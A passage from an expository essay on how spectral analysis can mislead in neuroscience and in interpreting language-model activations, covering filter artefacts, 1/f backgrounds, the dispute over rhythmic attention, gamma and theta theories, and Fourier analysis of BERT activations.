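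De Cheveigné and Nelken recommend that researchers publish their filter's response to a spike or a step, choose gentle filters, and, where possible, subtract a fitted trend instead of high-pass filtering. *Key Takeaways and References*, from a LibreTexts online textbook, advises anyone who needs a stronger filter to try it on artificial waveforms first.

### Cycles made from random numbers

A filter can also produce waves from random input that contains no spike. In 1927 the economist Eugen Slutsky took random digits from a lottery, added them up in overlapping groups of ten and got a curve that closely resembled an index of English business cycles. The statistician Udny Yule described related effects in the same period, and statisticians now call this the Slutsky–Yule effect.

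Smoothing alone produces slow, irregular swells, because neighbouring sums share most of their terms, but the spectrum is highest at frequency zero. A peak appears when the researcher also removes slow changes. As an example, we can take a long list of independent random values and average each value with its neighbour, nine times over, then replace each value by its difference from the one before. Each round of averaging multiplies the expected power at frequency f by cos²(πf), and taking differences multiplies it by 4 sin²(πf). The expected power is then proportional to

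$$\cos^{18}(\pi f)\,\sin^2(\pi f),$$

which is highest where tan(πf) = 1/3, at a period of 9.8 entries. The peak is broad, with at least half of its maximum power at all periods from about 6 to 20. A short stretch of the list can still show several convincing cycles.

Researchers routinely smooth data and remove trends, and they may not think of these two steps together as a band-pass filter. In this example, that filter alone determines the period of the waves. Smoothness also produces phantom principal components, but only when there are many recordings, whereas these waves appear in a single series.

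### Power without a rhythm

The power in brain recordings usually falls as frequency rises, roughly in proportion to 1/f^χ, where a larger exponent χ means a steeper fall. For a random walk, χ is about 2. This aperiodic background adds power to every frequency band, so a change in the background changes the power in each band.

For example, if χ rises from 1 to 1.5 while power at 30 Hz stays the same, power at 10 Hz rises by 73% and power at 90 Hz falls by 42%. A researcher who measured only the power in each band would report that the alpha rhythm became stronger and the gamma rhythm weaker, although the recording contains neither rhythm.

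In 2020 Thomas Donoghue and colleagues published a widely used method for separating the two. It fits the logarithm of the power spectrum with a straight line for the background and a bell-shaped bump for each rhythm:

$$\log_{10}P(f)=b-\chi\log_{10}f+\sum_j a_j\,e^{-(f-c_j)^2/(2w_j^2)}$$

Here b sets the height of the background, and a_j, c_j and w_j are the height, centre and width of bump j. In the example above, the fit would attribute the whole change to χ and find no rhythm.

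The fit can fail if the background isn't a straight line on logarithmic axes. Suppose the power is proportional to 1/(100 + f²), which is nearly flat at low frequencies and falls steeply at high ones. A straight line through the power at 1 Hz and 100 Hz on those axes predicts only a fifth of the true power at 10 Hz, and the fit may treat the excess as a broad alpha rhythm. The method can fit a background with a bend, but only if the researcher chooses that option. The method also fits the harmonics of a single wave as separate bumps.

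Short recordings can also make noise look rhythmic. In *Perplexity about periodicity repeats perpetually*, Re, Tosato and colleagues simulated 1,000 noise series in which each value was a fraction of the previous one plus a random step. The average spectrum fell smoothly, except at the lowest frequencies, where removing the trend had reduced power, but individual series often had clear peaks. The fit can describe such a peak as a rhythm, so researchers still need to compare its output with noise of the same length.

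### Does attention come in pulses?

A dispute about attention centres on this background. In a typical experiment, a person watches two places on a screen for a faint target. A flash draws attention to one of them, and the target appears after a delay that varies from trial to trial. Researchers plot the share of targets detected against the delay and compute the spectrum of the curve. In many studies, they found peaks, mostly between 3 and 8 Hz, and concluded that attention switches rhythmically between places several times a second.

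To test the peaks, researchers in these studies shuffled the delays among the trials many times and compared the real spectrum with those of the shuffled data. Brookshire (2022) objects in *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure* that shuffling removes every kind of order in time. If accuracy dips once after the flash and then recovers, the shuffled data lack the dip, so the real data can pass the test without containing a rhythm.

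Brookshire simulated experiments without rhythms and analysed them with the shuffling tests from two influential studies, one by Ayelet Landau and Pascal Fries in 2012 and the other by Ian Fiebelkorn and colleagues in 2013. He also tried two alternative tests. The first fits an autoregressive model, in which each value depends on the previous one and a random step, and compares the data with artificial curves generated by the model. The second, from climate science, estimates the background after smoothing away narrow peaks. The table shows how often each test found a false rhythm in 1,000 simulated experiments. A sound test should do so about 5% of the time or less.

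| Simulated accuracy over time | Shuffling (Landau and Fries) | Shuffling (Fiebelkorn et al.) | Autoregressive test | Climate-science test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Independent random values | 21.9% | 47.0% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Autoregressive noise | 22.6% | 73.8% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Random walk | 46.0% | 83.5% | 4.4% | 1.5% |

Brookshire then reanalysed 23 accuracy curves and similar series from four published studies. The original researchers had found significant rhythms in 11 of them, but neither alternative test found any.

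This is weaker evidence against rhythmic attention than it may seem, because both alternatives also miss many real rhythms. In Brookshire's own simulations, they detected few rhythms that were slower than 4 Hz or that changed accuracy by less than 20 percentage points between peak and trough. He claims only that the evidence can't distinguish rhythms from aperiodic patterns, not that the rhythms are absent.

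Re and colleagues, who include Landau and Fries, replied that the simulations were unfair. Brookshire had generated one random curve per experiment and used it for every trial of every participant. When Re and colleagues gave each trial, or even just each participant, a separate random curve, the shuffling tests had a false-positive rate close to 5%. They also corrected the scaling in Brookshire's autoregressive test, which raised its false-positive rate from 3% to 8%. When they simulated 4 Hz rhythms, each of his two tests detected fewer than half of them.

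The argument about false positives depends on whether people share a non-rhythmic response to the flash, which would make it right to simulate everyone with a single curve. Brookshire names two plausible candidates. People often miss a second target that follows a first by 100 to 500 milliseconds, and they are slow to return their attention to a place they have just attended to. A random walk only crudely imitates such effects, so the 46% and 83.5% in the table aren't estimates of how many published rhythms are false. Re and colleagues accept that a significant shuffling test shows that accuracy varies consistently after the flash, and that a researcher has to examine the shape of the whole spectrum before calling the variation periodic.

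In *Detecting behavioural oscillations with increased sensitivity*, Harris and Beale tried to make the autoregressive test more sensitive by applying it to each participant separately and then testing whether the participants' spectra exceed their backgrounds on average. With ten participants and simulated rhythms of 10 Hz, the revised test detected swings of 15 percentage points at least 90% of the time. They then reanalysed three of Brookshire's four data sets and found significant rhythms in 5 of 20 tests, with at least one in each data set, whereas the original studies had reported 9.

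Their simulations gave each participant an independent random curve. Re and colleagues had recommended a separate curve for every trial, but found that one per participant was enough to keep false positives low. One reviewer objected that the simulations therefore couldn't reveal false positives from non-rhythmic patterns that participants share. The journal eLife called the evidence incomplete for this reason. A simulation with shared patterns would be easy to run, and without it the five positive results don't settle the dispute.

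Xu, Badaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust evidence for theta-band rhythmicity in behavior across two dense-sampling datasets*, applied this method to a task in which people judged the tilt of a pattern after following an easy or a difficult rule. In an older data set with 34 participants, accuracy had a significant theta rhythm under both difficult rules but neither easy rule, after correction for the number of frequencies tested. In a new experiment with 26 participants, only one of the easy conditions had a significant rhythm.

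Each series that Xu and colleagues analyzed had only 11 time points, spread over half a second. Half a second of data can separate frequencies about 2 Hz apart, but they tested frequencies 0.6 Hz apart, so several significant frequencies in a row amount to little more than a single result. Their low-frequency results may also be biased. Harris and Beale advise against using their method below 3 Hz in one-second series, where a wave completes fewer than three cycles, because the fitted background is too low there and produces false positives. Many of the strongest results that Xu and colleagues report are at 3.75 Hz, which completes only about two cycles in half a second, so the same bias may affect them.

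Other recent results are also mixed. *Attention rhythmically samples multi-feature objects in working memory* (2022) reports similar theta rhythms with shuffling and with Brookshire's recommended method, although the details differed. *Mixed evidence for the rhythmicity of auditory perceptual judgements in humans*, a large study of hearing, drew random samples of its participants and mostly found significant effects in fewer than half of the samples. Tosato, Dumas and Rohenkohl (2025) tested whether people's vision fluctuates rhythmically after they press a button. They found no rhythm in the data as a whole, but they found one of about 17 Hz when they split the trials or the participants into groups, for example by how engaged people were. Each split adds another chance of a false positive, so such a finding needs to be confirmed in a new experiment with the split chosen in advance.

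*Human attention-guided visual perception is governed by rhythmic oscillations and aperiodic timescales* covers five experiments and argues that attention has both rhythmic and aperiodic temporal structure. If this is right, a test that detects any temporal structure will keep giving positive results, whether or not a rhythm contributes to them.

### Sharp waves and false coupling

Even a real rhythm can produce spectral peaks that look like other rhythms. Quinn, Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Within-cycle instantaneous frequency profiles report oscillatory waveform dynamics*, found that the average theta wave in the mouse hippocampus rises quickly and falls slowly. Like the square-wave weights of some small networks, a wave of this shape has harmonics. If it repeats eight times a second, its spectrum can also have peaks at 16, 24, 32 Hz and so on. A researcher who treats each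 frequency band as a separate rhythm may then report theta, beta and gamma rhythms when there is only one wave.

Harmonics can also look like cooperation between rhythms. In cross-frequency coupling, the strength of a fast rhythm depends on the phase of a slow one, and many neuroscientists think that the brain uses such coupling to coordinate its activity. To look for it, they filter a recording once for the slow band and once for the fast band, then check whether the fast signal is strongest at a particular phase of the slow one. Suppose an 8 Hz wave has equally strong harmonics at 56 and 64 Hz, and the fast filter passes both. Their sum is

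$$\cos(2\pi\cdot56t)+\cos(2\pi\cdot64t)=2\cos(2\pi\cdot4t)\,\cos(2\pi\cdot60t).$$

The recording contains one repeating wave, and its sharp edge makes the fast filter ring once per cycle. The ringing looks like a 60 Hz rhythm whose amplitude, |2 cos(2π·4t)|, rises and falls eight times a second, in step with the slow wave.

A narrower filter would remove this false coupling, but it would remove real coupling too. A 60 Hz rhythm that truly grows and shrinks eight times a second can have the form

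$$(1+\cos(2\pi\cdot8t))\cos(2\pi\cdot60t)=\cos(2\pi\cdot60t)+\tfrac12\cos(2\pi\cdot52t)+\tfrac12\cos(2\pi\cdot68t).$$

A filter from 55 to 65 Hz would keep only the first term, whose amplitude is constant. Juhan Aru and colleagues discussed this requirement for filters in a 2015 review of coupling methods. They also warned that a stimulus can affect slow and fast activity at the same time, so the two vary together even though neither influences the other.

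Research on Parkinson's disease provides a well-known example of the problem with wave shape. Researchers had found that gamma activity in patients' motor cortex was strongly coupled to the beta rhythm, and that deep brain stimulation reduced the coupling. In 2017 Scott Cole, Bradley Voytek and colleagues reanalysed such recordings and found that the beta waves had sharp peaks, which stimulation made smoother. The sharpness of the waves correlated almost perfectly with the measured coupling. The change in the signal is real and may be medically useful, but it could be a change in the shape of one rhythm rather than in how two rhythms interact.

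Another form of coupling concerns only phases. Two rhythms are phase-locked at a ratio of five to one if the fast one always completes five cycles for each cycle of the slow one. In short recordings, unrelated waves can easily seem to do this. An exact five-to-one ratio with an 8 Hz wave requires 40 Hz, so a 40.5 Hz wave drifts from it by half a cycle per second. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, the locking between these two waves is 0.64 over one second but zero over ten. Filtered noise behaves in much the same way, because a filter makes its phase advance at a nearly steady rate. Robson Scheffer-Teixeira and Adriano Tort showed in 2016 that this effect and unsuitable control data can together make theta–gamma phase-locking appear statistically significant in pure noise. When they used controls built from equally short stretches, they found no convincing evidence of such locking in the rat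 hippocampus.

The slow signal doesn't have to be a rhythm. Brookshire cites evidence that the strength of fast brain activity can follow the "phase" of slow, aperiodic fluctuations. In bats, which have no slow rhythm in the hippocampus, neurons still fire in time with irregular changes in the local field potential. Such coupling may matter for brain function, but it doesn't show that the brain has a regular rhythm.

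The best protection against misreading harmonics is to look at the wave before filtering it into bands. Quinn and colleagues describe the whole shape of each cycle by measuring how fast it progresses from moment to moment. They found that individual theta cycles varied greatly in shape around the average, and that some shapes were related to the mouse's speed. So if coupling seems to increase when an animal runs faster, a researcher first has to rule out a change in wave shape.

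### Bursts that average into a rhythm

Brain signals are noisy, so researchers usually average over many trials. The neuroscientist Stephanie Jones argued in a 2016 review that averaging can make brief bursts look like a sustained rhythm. Suppose each trial lasts 1.5 seconds and contains one 150-millisecond beta burst at a random time. On average, one trial in ten has a burst at any given moment. The average power is then constant at a tenth of a burst's power, as it would be if every trial contained a weak, continuous rhythm.

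Power is never negative, so the bursts add up in the average instead of cancelling. If the average doubles, the bursts may have become more frequent, longer or stronger, and each suggests a different explanation. Also in 2016, Mikael Lundqvist and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys holding items in memory. The monkeys' gamma activity came in brief bursts that varied in time and frequency, which a theory of memory based on a steady rhythm would not predict.

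Averaging can also hide a rhythm's frequency. Liu and colleagues note that if brief bursts have different frequencies in different trials, the average shows a broad increase in power and hides the narrowband rhythm in each trial.

The remedy is to examine single trials and report how often bursts occur and how long they last. But filtered noise also swells and fades. The output of a 13 to 30 Hz filter rises and falls over roughly 1/17 of a second, so noise will produce apparent bursts at any threshold it can cross. The burst count means little unless it is compared with the count from noise with a similar background spectrum.

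### Which errors can happen in a network?

The errors that come from the arithmetic of the analysis can all occur with network activations.

| Error | How it could arise in a network | A first check |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | A band-pass filter over token positions turns one very large activation into several cycles | Look at the unfiltered values |
| Trends | Activations that drift through a text or through the layers have extra power at low frequencies | Compare with series that drift in the same way but don't repeat |
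| Short series | In a model with 32 layers, one value per layer gives only 16 frequencies above zero | Count how many cycles the data contain |
| Harmonics | A feature that switches on at regular intervals produces several peaks | Plot the feature itself and compare the phases of the peaks |
| Averaging | An average over prompts or neurons combines brief patterns into one that none of them has | Look at single prompts and single neurons |

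A filter that runs in both directions is especially misleading in language models that process text from left to right. The activations at a token can't depend on later tokens, but the filtered activations can, so the model may appear to anticipate a word it hasn't processed yet.

Artificial networks don't have the errors that come from measuring living tissue. A researcher can copy activations directly from the computer's memory, without interference from electrodes, power lines, muscles or eye movements, and running the same prompt again gives practically the same numbers. In the brain, a voltage from one source spreads through tissue to many electrodes, so two distant regions can seem to share a rhythm that only one of them produces. Activations in a network don't spread this way. The residual stream does add the outputs of many layers, but a researcher can record each output before the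 network adds it.

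## When a brain rhythm is real, does it do any work?

A brain rhythm that is not an artefact of filters or noise may be a cause, a carrier or a by-product. It is a cause if later activity would be different without it, and a carrier if neurons convey information through the point in the cycle at which they fire. It is a by-product if the processes that produce it would work equally well without it. A power spectrum can look the same in all three cases, so neuroscientists have had to distinguish them by intervening in the rhythms themselves.

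### A circuit that rings

Many rhythms seem to arise between excitatory cells, which make other cells more likely to fire, and inhibitory cells, which make them less likely to. When the excitatory cells become more active, they excite the inhibitory cells, which then suppress the excitatory cells. With less excitation, the inhibitory cells also become less active, and the cycle can start again. *Effect of steady-state response versus excitatory/inhibitory balance on spiking synchronization* describes this loop as one of two ways the brain produces gamma rhythms. In the other, inhibitory cells produce the rhythm among themselves.

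A very simple version needs only two quantities, E and I, which measure how far each group's activity is above or below its usual level:

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=-gE-wI+\text{input},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=wE-gI$$

Here w is the strength of the groups' influence on each other, and g is the rate at which each returns to normal. After a single brief pulse of input, E follows e^(−gt) cos wt, a wave that dies away. If w is 251 per second and g is 50 per second, the wave has a frequency of 40 Hz and each crest is 29% as high as the one before. A steady wave of input to the excitatory cells changes their activity about nine times as much at 40 Hz as at 8 Hz. If the input is random, with equal power at all frequencies, the spectrum of E therefore has a peak near 40 Hz.

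The gamma peak is real, but the circuit that produces it may exist only to keep excitation under control. Merker (2016), in *Cortical Gamma Oscillations*, argues that gamma appears whenever the cortex is active because excitation and inhibition have to balance, and that this may be enough to explain why gamma varies with attention and other mental processes. He compares gamma to the blood-oxygen signal in brain scans, which also follows mental activity but does not carry it out.

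Even detailed features of a rhythm can follow from such a circuit. *Differential burst dynamics of slow and fast gamma rhythms* (2026) compares two gamma rhythms in monkey visual cortex and finds that the slower one starts later and comes in longer bursts. Slowing the inhibitory cells in a simple two-group model reproduced the lower frequency, the later start and the longer bursts. These features can therefore arise without a separate function for each, though the brain may still use them.

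### Does gamma bind or route information?

Wolf Singer and colleagues proposed that gamma solves the binding problem. When someone sees a red ball next to a blue box, different neurons respond to the colours and the shapes, and the brain has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. They suggested that neurons responding to the same object fire in synchrony.

Pascal Fries proposed that gamma also routes signals between brain areas, a theory called communication through coherence. *Integration, coincidence detection and resonance in networks of spiking neurons* explains that synchronous input also activates inhibitory cells in the receiving area, which creates alternating periods of low and high excitability. Signals have more effect if they arrive when excitability is high, so an area could respond more strongly to one source than another by aligning its cycle with that source.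 The same paper describes an opposing view that the cortex transmits signals best when its neurons are not synchronised.

Ray and Maunsell, in *Differences in gamma frequencies across visual cortex restrict their possible use*, object that these functions require a consistent frequency across the groups of neurons that respond to a stimulus. They showed striped patches to two monkeys and recorded from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Their conference abstract, *Contrast dependent changes in Monkey V1 gamma frequency undermine its reliability* (2010), reports that gamma's peak frequency rose from about 38 Hz at 25% contrast to about 53 Hz at full contrast. Of two groups oscillating at these frequencies, the faster would gain a full cycle on the slower 15 times a second. When contrast varied across a large patch, the frequency differed significantly between sites only 0.4 millimetres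 apart. Gamma also made up no more than a few percent of the signal's power on average. Ray and Maunsell conclude that, at least in V1, gamma is a poor candidate for binding or communication, and that it looks more like a resonance between local excitation and inhibition.

One reply comes from the mathematics of coupled oscillators, which can pull each other away from their natural frequencies. Suppose that two circuits would differ by Δ hertz if left alone, and that K, also in hertz, measures how strongly they adjust to each other. In a standard simple model, their phase difference φ changes as

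$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt}=2\pi\,(\Delta-K\sin\varphi).$$

If K is larger than Δ, the phase difference settles at a fixed value and both circuits run at the same frequency. With Δ = 3 and K = 4, one lags the other by 49 degrees, or about 3.4 milliseconds at 40 Hz. With K = 2 they never lock, but their phase difference is still within a quarter cycle of a preferred value 73% of the time. This reply only partly answers the objection. Ray and Maunsell found different frequencies at neighbouring sites while the circuits were connected, so those sites can't have been fully locked.

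Two areas may still share a rhythm as its frequency changes. In 2013 Mark Roberts and colleagues reported robust gamma coherence between V1 and the next visual area, V2, with the frequencies in both areas shifting together. This makes routing between the areas possible, but V2 receives much of its input from V1, so V2's rhythm may simply follow V1's.

Gamma could also help without acting as a shared clock. *For things needing your attention* (2015) distinguishes the idea that gamma represents information in the fine timing of spikes from the idea that it amplifies signals by synchronising a local group of neurons. A frequency that shifts with contrast is mainly a problem for a timing code, because neurons that fire together can have a stronger effect on the next area whether they do so at 38 Hz or 53 Hz.

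### Driving gamma with light

To test whether a rhythm has effects, researchers can create one. In optogenetics, they make one type of cell produce a light-sensitive channel, so that flashes of light cause only those cells to fire. *Driving fast-spiking cells induces gamma rhythm and controls sensory responses* (Cardin, Carlén and colleagues, 2009) used this method in the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. Light flashed at rates from 8 to 200 Hz activated fast-spiking cells, a type of inhibitory cell, in some anaesthetised mice and excitatory cells in others.

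Driving the fast-spiking cells between 20 and 80 Hz increased the power of the local field potential at the driven frequency. Driving them at 8 Hz had no such effect, although they fired reliably on every flash. Driving excitatory cells increased power only between 8 and 24 Hz. The lack of an increase at higher rates is harder to interpret, because the excitatory cells no longer fired reliably on each flash.

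Other results suggest that the circuit itself resonates, which a 40 Hz peak during 40 Hz flashes might not show on its own. Flashes at random intervals also increased gamma specifically, and brighter light made the increase larger without moving it to other frequencies. Drugs that blocked excitatory signals between cells largely eliminated the induced gamma, even though the fast-spiking cells kept firing. A single flash during natural gamma also shifted the timing of the cycles that followed.

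Cardin and colleagues then drove the fast-spiking cells at 40 Hz and moved a whisker once, at one of five points in the cycle. The size, delay and precision of the excitatory cells' responses depended on this timing. A gamma rhythm can therefore control how the cortex responds to touch, but the experiment didn't show whether this changes what an animal perceives.

In 2014 Joshua Siegle, Dominique Pritchett and Christopher Moore tested this in awake mice that licked a spout when they felt their whiskers move. On some trials, they used light to drive the fast-spiking cells at 40 Hz. They first used 17 movements recorded from a whisker brushing against sandpaper. On average across four mice, the light improved detection of eight of the nine hardest movements but impaired detection of seven of the eight easiest.

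Light might have had this effect simply by increasing inhibition, so they also varied the timing. They moved the whisker at 40 Hz too, starting each movement 2.5, 7.5, 12.5, 17.5 or 22.5 milliseconds after a flash. For weak movements, detection improved only at 12.5 milliseconds, in seven of eight mice. It got worse at 7.5 milliseconds and didn't change significantly at the other delays. A signal from the whisker takes 8 to 10 milliseconds to reach the cortex, so with the 12.5-millisecond delay it arrived 20 to 23 milliseconds after the flash. By then the inhibition had faded, and the next burst had not begun.

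This is good evidence that timing has a causal effect, because the amount and frequency of the light were the same at every delay. It doesn't show that the effect requires a rhythm. Siegle and colleagues acknowledge that a single burst of inhibition about 20 milliseconds before the signal arrives might work just as well, and they didn't test other driving frequencies. They also couldn't fully explain the effect from the neurons they recorded. Average firing fell, and spikes became more precisely timed at the best delay, but neither change predicted the worse detection at 7.5 milliseconds.

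Driving a rhythm shows what it can do when it is strong and regular. Natural gamma is weaker, comes in short bursts and need not coincide with a touch. Siegle and colleagues found more natural gamma before and during successful detection of weak movements, but they had usable data from only two mice for this comparison and called the result far from conclusive. In later recordings from Moore's laboratory, stronger gamma in the local field potential was associated with worse detection. Successful detection was associated with more regular firing, at gamma rates, in a group of fast-spiking cells that did not respond to touch.

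The effect may also depend on which cells researchers stimulate. In another 2014 study, Mark Histed and John Maunsell trained mice to detect direct stimulation of excitatory cells in the visual cortex. The mice's success depended on the total amount of stimulation, and delivering it in a gamma rhythm gave no advantage. Han, Shapley and Xing (2021) review the wider evidence in *Gamma rhythms in the visual cortex* and conclude that gamma rhythms are "still a mystery".

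### Theta waves and grid cells

The functions proposed in the gamma dispute are fairly general. Research on navigation produced a much more precise theory, in which waves calculate an animal's position. The theory concerns grid cells, which are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor.

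When rodents move, their hippocampus has a strong theta rhythm. *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location* describes how a cell's spikes come earlier and earlier in the theta cycle as the animal crosses a place where the cell fires. The cell therefore seems to follow a slightly faster rhythm than the surrounding theta. Two waves with slightly different frequencies interfere, drifting in and out of step. In his 2025 memoir, *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Neil Burgess recalls that the discovery of grid cells immediately reminded him and John O'Keefe of interference patterns.

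The resulting models contain a baseline wave of frequency f₀ and several other waves whose frequencies depend on the animal's movement. If v_i is the animal's speed in direction i, the corresponding wave has the frequency

$$f_i=f_0+\beta v_i.$$

Because frequency is the rate of change of phase and speed is the rate of change of position, the phase difference between this wave and the baseline is 2πβ times the distance the animal has moved in direction i. For example, if f₀ is 8 Hz and β is 0.025 cycles per centimetre, the wave has a frequency of 8.5 Hz when a rat runs at 20 centimetres per second in direction i. It comes back into step with the baseline every two seconds, or every 40 centimetres. At half the speed, this takes four seconds, but the rat still covers 40 centimetres.

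The waves are therefore in step along parallel bands across the floor. *Network mechanisms of grid cells* explains that waves with preferred directions 60 degrees apart produce bands that cross in a hexagonal pattern. In the example, neighbouring crossings are 46 centimetres apart. A cell that fires only where all the waves are in step would be a grid cell.

In 2011 this theory seemed to pass a causal test. Mark Brandon and colleagues, and separately Julie Koenig and colleagues, silenced rats' medial septum, a region that drives theta. Theta weakened and the grid patterns broke down. But in the same year Michael Yartsev and colleagues found grid cells in crawling fruit bats that had no continuous theta rhythm, and the cells did not fire in a theta rhythm either.

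One problem with the rat experiments is that the septum both drives theta and supplies the entorhinal cortex with acetylcholine, a chemical that changes how neurons respond. *How reduction of theta rhythm by medial septum inactivation may covary with* proposes that the loss of acetylcholine could have disrupted the grids, with the weaker theta as a side effect of inactivating the septum.

Defenders of theta can reply that bats and rats may differ. *Theta Oscillations Gate the Transmission of Reliable Sequences* suggests that the entorhinal network in bats may receive stronger input, which kept activity stable without theta in the paper's simulations. It also points out that a network's sensitivity can vary with the phase of a signal whose frequency varies. This reply supports a role for theta in rats, but in this model that role is to make sequences of activity reliable, not to build the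 grid from interference.

Because f₀ drops out of the phase difference, some versions of the interference model still produce grids when f₀ is zero, so the bat results don't refute them. But *How reduction of theta rhythm by medial septum inactivation may covary with* points out that, if those versions were right, silencing theta should not have destroyed the grids in rats. Those versions therefore lose the support that the rat results gave the model.

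*From A to Z* describes the main rival, attractor models, which do not need oscillations. In these models, connections between the cells maintain a packet of activity, and signals about the animal's speed and direction move it around the network. Recordings from inside grid cells fit these models better, because slow rises in voltage predicted where the cells fired better than theta did. Theta may still act as a carrier. The phase at which a cell fires gives information about how far the animal has crossed the area where the cell fires, beyond what the number of spikes shows. This does not establish whether other neurons use that information.

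### The brain waves of a microprocessor

Nobody knows in advance what the right answer is for the brain, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience methods on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip from early home computers and game consoles, as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), a parable about scientists who study computers with brain scans and hammer blows, anticipated the idea.

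To imitate local field potentials, Jonas and Kording added up the switching of transistors in several regions of the chip, gave more weight to those near the centre of each region, and smoothed the result. The signals looked much like brain recordings. Their power fell with frequency roughly as a power law, which some neuroscientists interpret as a sign that the brain is poised between order and disorder. Each region also had its own rhythms.

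The spectra explain little about how the chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers to circuits that add or compare them. The rhythms may reflect operations that repeat, but Jonas and Kording regard their frequencies and locations as by-products of the computation. Modelling the chip as a set of coupled oscillators would make little sense. They also note that a single type of transistor produced this variety of rhythms, so a rich spectrum doesn't require many kinds of component. They report no null model for the peaks, and the smoothing must have removed some high frequencies, but neither affects their argument that the spectra don't explain the chip.

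The chip does contain one rhythm that it can't work without, its clock, which keeps the transistors in step. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time, some of which closely followed the clock signals. The method correctly found a rhythm with a real function, but that finding explains almost nothing about how the chip adds two numbers.

Other methods produced more specific errors. Disabling any one of 186 transistors stopped one game from starting but not the other two. These transistors perform simple operations that many programs can use, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that some are specific to Donkey Kong. The activity of some transistors also varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.

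Brains differ from microprocessors in ways that could weaken the comparison. Neurons are noisy, slow and varied, work in parallel on a huge scale, and typically have far more inputs than a transistor. The brain also evolved rather than being designed by a small team. Jonas and Kording agree that these differences call for caution, but argue that many of them should make the chip easier to understand. It is small, its parts are identical and behave predictably, and researchers can record or disable every one.

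That answer doesn't cover every difference, because a method may depend on a feature that brains have and chips lack, such as specialised cell types. Cardin and colleagues could test a theory of gamma because fast-spiking cells are a distinct group with a known effect on their neighbours, whereas the chip has no equivalent group of transistors.

The chip experiments were also limited because starting three games involves many operations at once, and nobody controlled which instruction the chip was carrying out. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known such circuits existed. Their results therefore show the risk of applying standard analyses without a hypothesis, but don't prove that neuroscience methods can't work.

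The choice of axis matters too. Nanda and colleagues took their spectrum over the numbers being added, while the chip's spectra are taken over time. The chip's spectra can show how often something repeats, but the numbers the chip adds are not on their axis.

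## What do spectra over token positions, layers and eigenvalues show?

Besides spectra over the numbers in a sum, researchers compute spectra over the token positions in a text or the layers of a language model, or list the eigenvalues of the model's activations. They have used these spectra to separate grammar from topic, detect false answers and track training. In each case, a much simpler property of the data can explain part of the result.

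### Slow and fast activity along a text

Tamkin and colleagues tested what BERT's slow and fast activity contains by keeping one of five frequency bands at a time and training a new classifier on it. The slowest band was best for identifying a document's topic, and did much better than the unfiltered activations. A middle band was best for recognising what a speaker is doing in a conversation, such as apologising or hedging. The fastest band was the best of the five for identifying parts of speech, but the unfiltered activations did better.

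Tamkin and colleagues then built the filters into BERT. They split the final layer's 768 entries into five groups, restricted each group to one frequency band and trained the model further. The new model was more accurate than a normal BERT with the same extra training on topics (51.0% versus 32.2%) and conversation (54.0% versus 47.1%), but less accurate on parts of speech (94.4% versus 95.9%). It was also better at predicting words inside a gap of 100 hidden tokens, so the filters made it rely more on distant context.

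The slowest band helps a classifier identify topics because every token in a document has the same topic, and this band contains little besides the average over the whole text. At each token, the filter therefore gives the classifier evidence from up to 512 tokens. If a filter removes the average, a linear classifier's score for each topic has the same mean in every document, so the classifier can hardly identify the topic. In the modified BERT, classifiers identified 45.1% of topics from the slowest group of entries and 5.3% from the fastest, about chance for 20 topics. This contrast shows that the average contains readable information about the topic, but BERT itself may not use slow waves, since almost any network that represents words would produce the same contrast.

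The widths of the bands can also mislead. *Interpreting Transformers using Spectral Analysis*, a Stanford student project by Jha, Mohanty and Garg, applied the same bands to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which they had trained to rate reviews. For one sample review, the fastest band's share of the power fell from 67% in the first layer to 47% in the last, while the slowest band's share rose from 5% to 19%. They concluded that the model relies mostly on single words and pairs of words. But the fastest band covers 382 of the 512 frequencies and the slowest covers only two, so pure noise would have 75% of its power in the fastest band and 0.4% in the slowest. The activations were therefore slower than noise in every layer. Some of the slow power may come from padding, since a 200-word review fills only about half of a 512-token input.

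Jha and colleagues also interpreted a peak with a period of about nine tokens as a sign that the eighth and ninth tokens, "exceptional room", were important. But a period doesn't indicate a position in the text. A single unusual activation would spread its power over all frequencies, wherever it occurred.

A newer approach treats the tokens as a graph, a set of points joined by links, and replaces sine waves with patterns that vary smoothly or sharply across the links. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) reports that measures based on these patterns separate chaotic number sequences from periodic ones in most layers of a model. The separation alone doesn't show that the model has detected the period, because a periodic sequence repeats the same numbers, which makes many of its activations similar anyway. *Phase Structure in Rotary Attention*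 (2026) likewise notes that a transform along a text can exist without the model computing it, and that any meaning researchers attach to a band is a hypothesis.

### Why attention smooths

Activations may become slower with depth simply because attention averages. At each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it reads, with positive weights that add up to one. *Wavy Transformer* (2025) compares this to diffusion. If x_i is a token's value and x̄_i is the weighted average, a layer of this kind changes the value to

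$$x_i+\tau\,(\bar x_i-x_i),\qquad 0<\tau<1.$$

Each layer moves values toward the average. For example, if x̄_i is the average of the two neighbouring tokens and τ is 1/2, each layer multiplies a wave of frequency f by cos²(πf). A constant stays the same, and a pattern that alternates from token to token disappears after one layer. After 12 layers, a wave with a period of 64 tokens keeps 97% of its height, while one with a period of 8 keeps 15%.

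*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that attention is a low-pass filter for any weights, as long as every token attends at least slightly to every other. Many language models don't meet this condition, because their tokens can't attend to later ones. In this proof, "low frequency" means only the average over all tokens, and everything else counts as high frequency. A single head that attends almost entirely to the previous token barely smooths the signal, because it shifts it by one position, which changes the phases but hardly affects the power.

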